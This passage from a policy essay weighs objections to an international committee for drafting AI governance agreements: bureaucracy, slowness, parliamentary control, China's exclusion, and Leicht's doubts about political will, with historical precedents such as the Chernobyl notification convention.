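A White House official worried that France's G7 proposal would create unnecessary bureaucracy, UA.News reported. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. Another committee could take the same few experts away from more useful work.

Governments could limit this cost by giving an existing body a drafting mandate with an expiry date. Expiry dates don't always work, since the EU's "temporary" agriculture committee lasted more than sixty years. Requiring every member to approve a renewal would be safer, because the committee would end unless it had produced something they all valued. But this would let one government close a useful committee. None of these measures would satisfy a government that objects to making joint commitments at all.

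### Whether it would be too slow

Wilkinson and colleagues expect consensus-based forums to be too slow for an AI emergency, which is a good reason not to put the committee in charge of emergencies. The committee could prepare definitions and procedures in advance, and governments could use hotlines and technical teams when an emergency occurs.

Slowness is a more serious problem for drafting. Developers could release several generations of models in the 24 months that Camelli and de Mooij propose for their roadmap. The committee could start with narrow clauses that take months rather than years, and keep technical numbers in annexes. But governments would still need a full amendment to cover a new kind of risk, as with the Montreal Protocol, and even a good committee would sometimes finish too late.

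### Whether parliaments would lose control

Officials who draft in private can leave a parliament with a finished text that it can only accept or reject. Governments could partly address this problem by showing parliaments the mandate before drafting begins and the zero draft soon after. Jelinek and colleagues also propose a formal public consultation, with a separate secretariat for civil society and countries outside the G20.

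Ratification gives parliaments a further check on many treaties, but much of the committee's early work would probably be on voluntary texts, which governments can often adopt without a vote in parliament. Democratic control would therefore be weakest for the agreements that officials could finish most easily. A government could commit to putting these texts before its parliament too, though this would slow the process somewhat.

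### Whether China would be left out

If allies wrote the rules alone, China would have little reason to follow them. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Brookings. Officials in the two groups might then define the same risks in incompatible ways.

Allies could draft a text that other countries could join later on equal terms. This worked for the Antarctic Treaty, which the People's Republic of China joined in 1983 after having no part in writing it. But that was 24 years after the signing, and few people think countries have that long to reach an agreement on AI. China could also reasonably object to being offered only a text that its rivals had already finished.

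A better option may be to use the US-China dialogue to negotiate a few shared definitions while a larger committee works on the rest. The Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear risks could be a good starting point, because neither government wants others to gain dangerous capabilities. Cybersecurity is harder, since each country would be discussing methods it might use against the other.

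### Leicht's argument that political support is missing

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* raises the deepest objection, arguing that better institutional designs can't make up for a lack of political incentives. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, Leicht thinks neither great power has reason to accept outside limits, and adds that middle powers have little leverage. On this view, governments don't yet want to solve the problem that a committee would address.

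Leicht also doubts that early drafts would survive. As governments learn more about AI, they change their minds about which risks matter, and decisions pass from technical officials to political leaders. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical regulation and almost failed after AI became politically important. Leaders had little reason to trust compromises that officials had made under different priorities. On this view, the important agreements will come from hurried meetings of leaders after something has gone wrong.

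Part of the reply is in Leicht's own recommendation to have narrow, modular proposals, written in the language of the relevant policy field, ready "in the drawer" for leaders to use in a crisis. Think tanks could write them, but national officials would know which clauses their ministries could accept and which laws would have to change. Because the proposals would be modular, leaders could reject most of a package and still adopt, for example, its clause on incident notification.

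The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 supports this reply. Governments were able to adopt a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents within five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on the subject in 1985. Leicht's own example of reactive diplomacy, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, also required more than a crisis meeting. Negotiators spent about 20 months on it after an interim deal, and it included long technical annexes.

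These cases show that preparation can help once leaders want an agreement, but not that it can make them want one. Leicht's argument has held up well on this point. The United States refused France's modest G7 proposal in October 2026, even after a summer of serious AI incidents. Governments have shown more interest in incident channels, which require less of them. A committee could start by working on these channels with a small staff and a short mandate, but it would have little chance of negotiating limits on training until the United States and China both wanted them.
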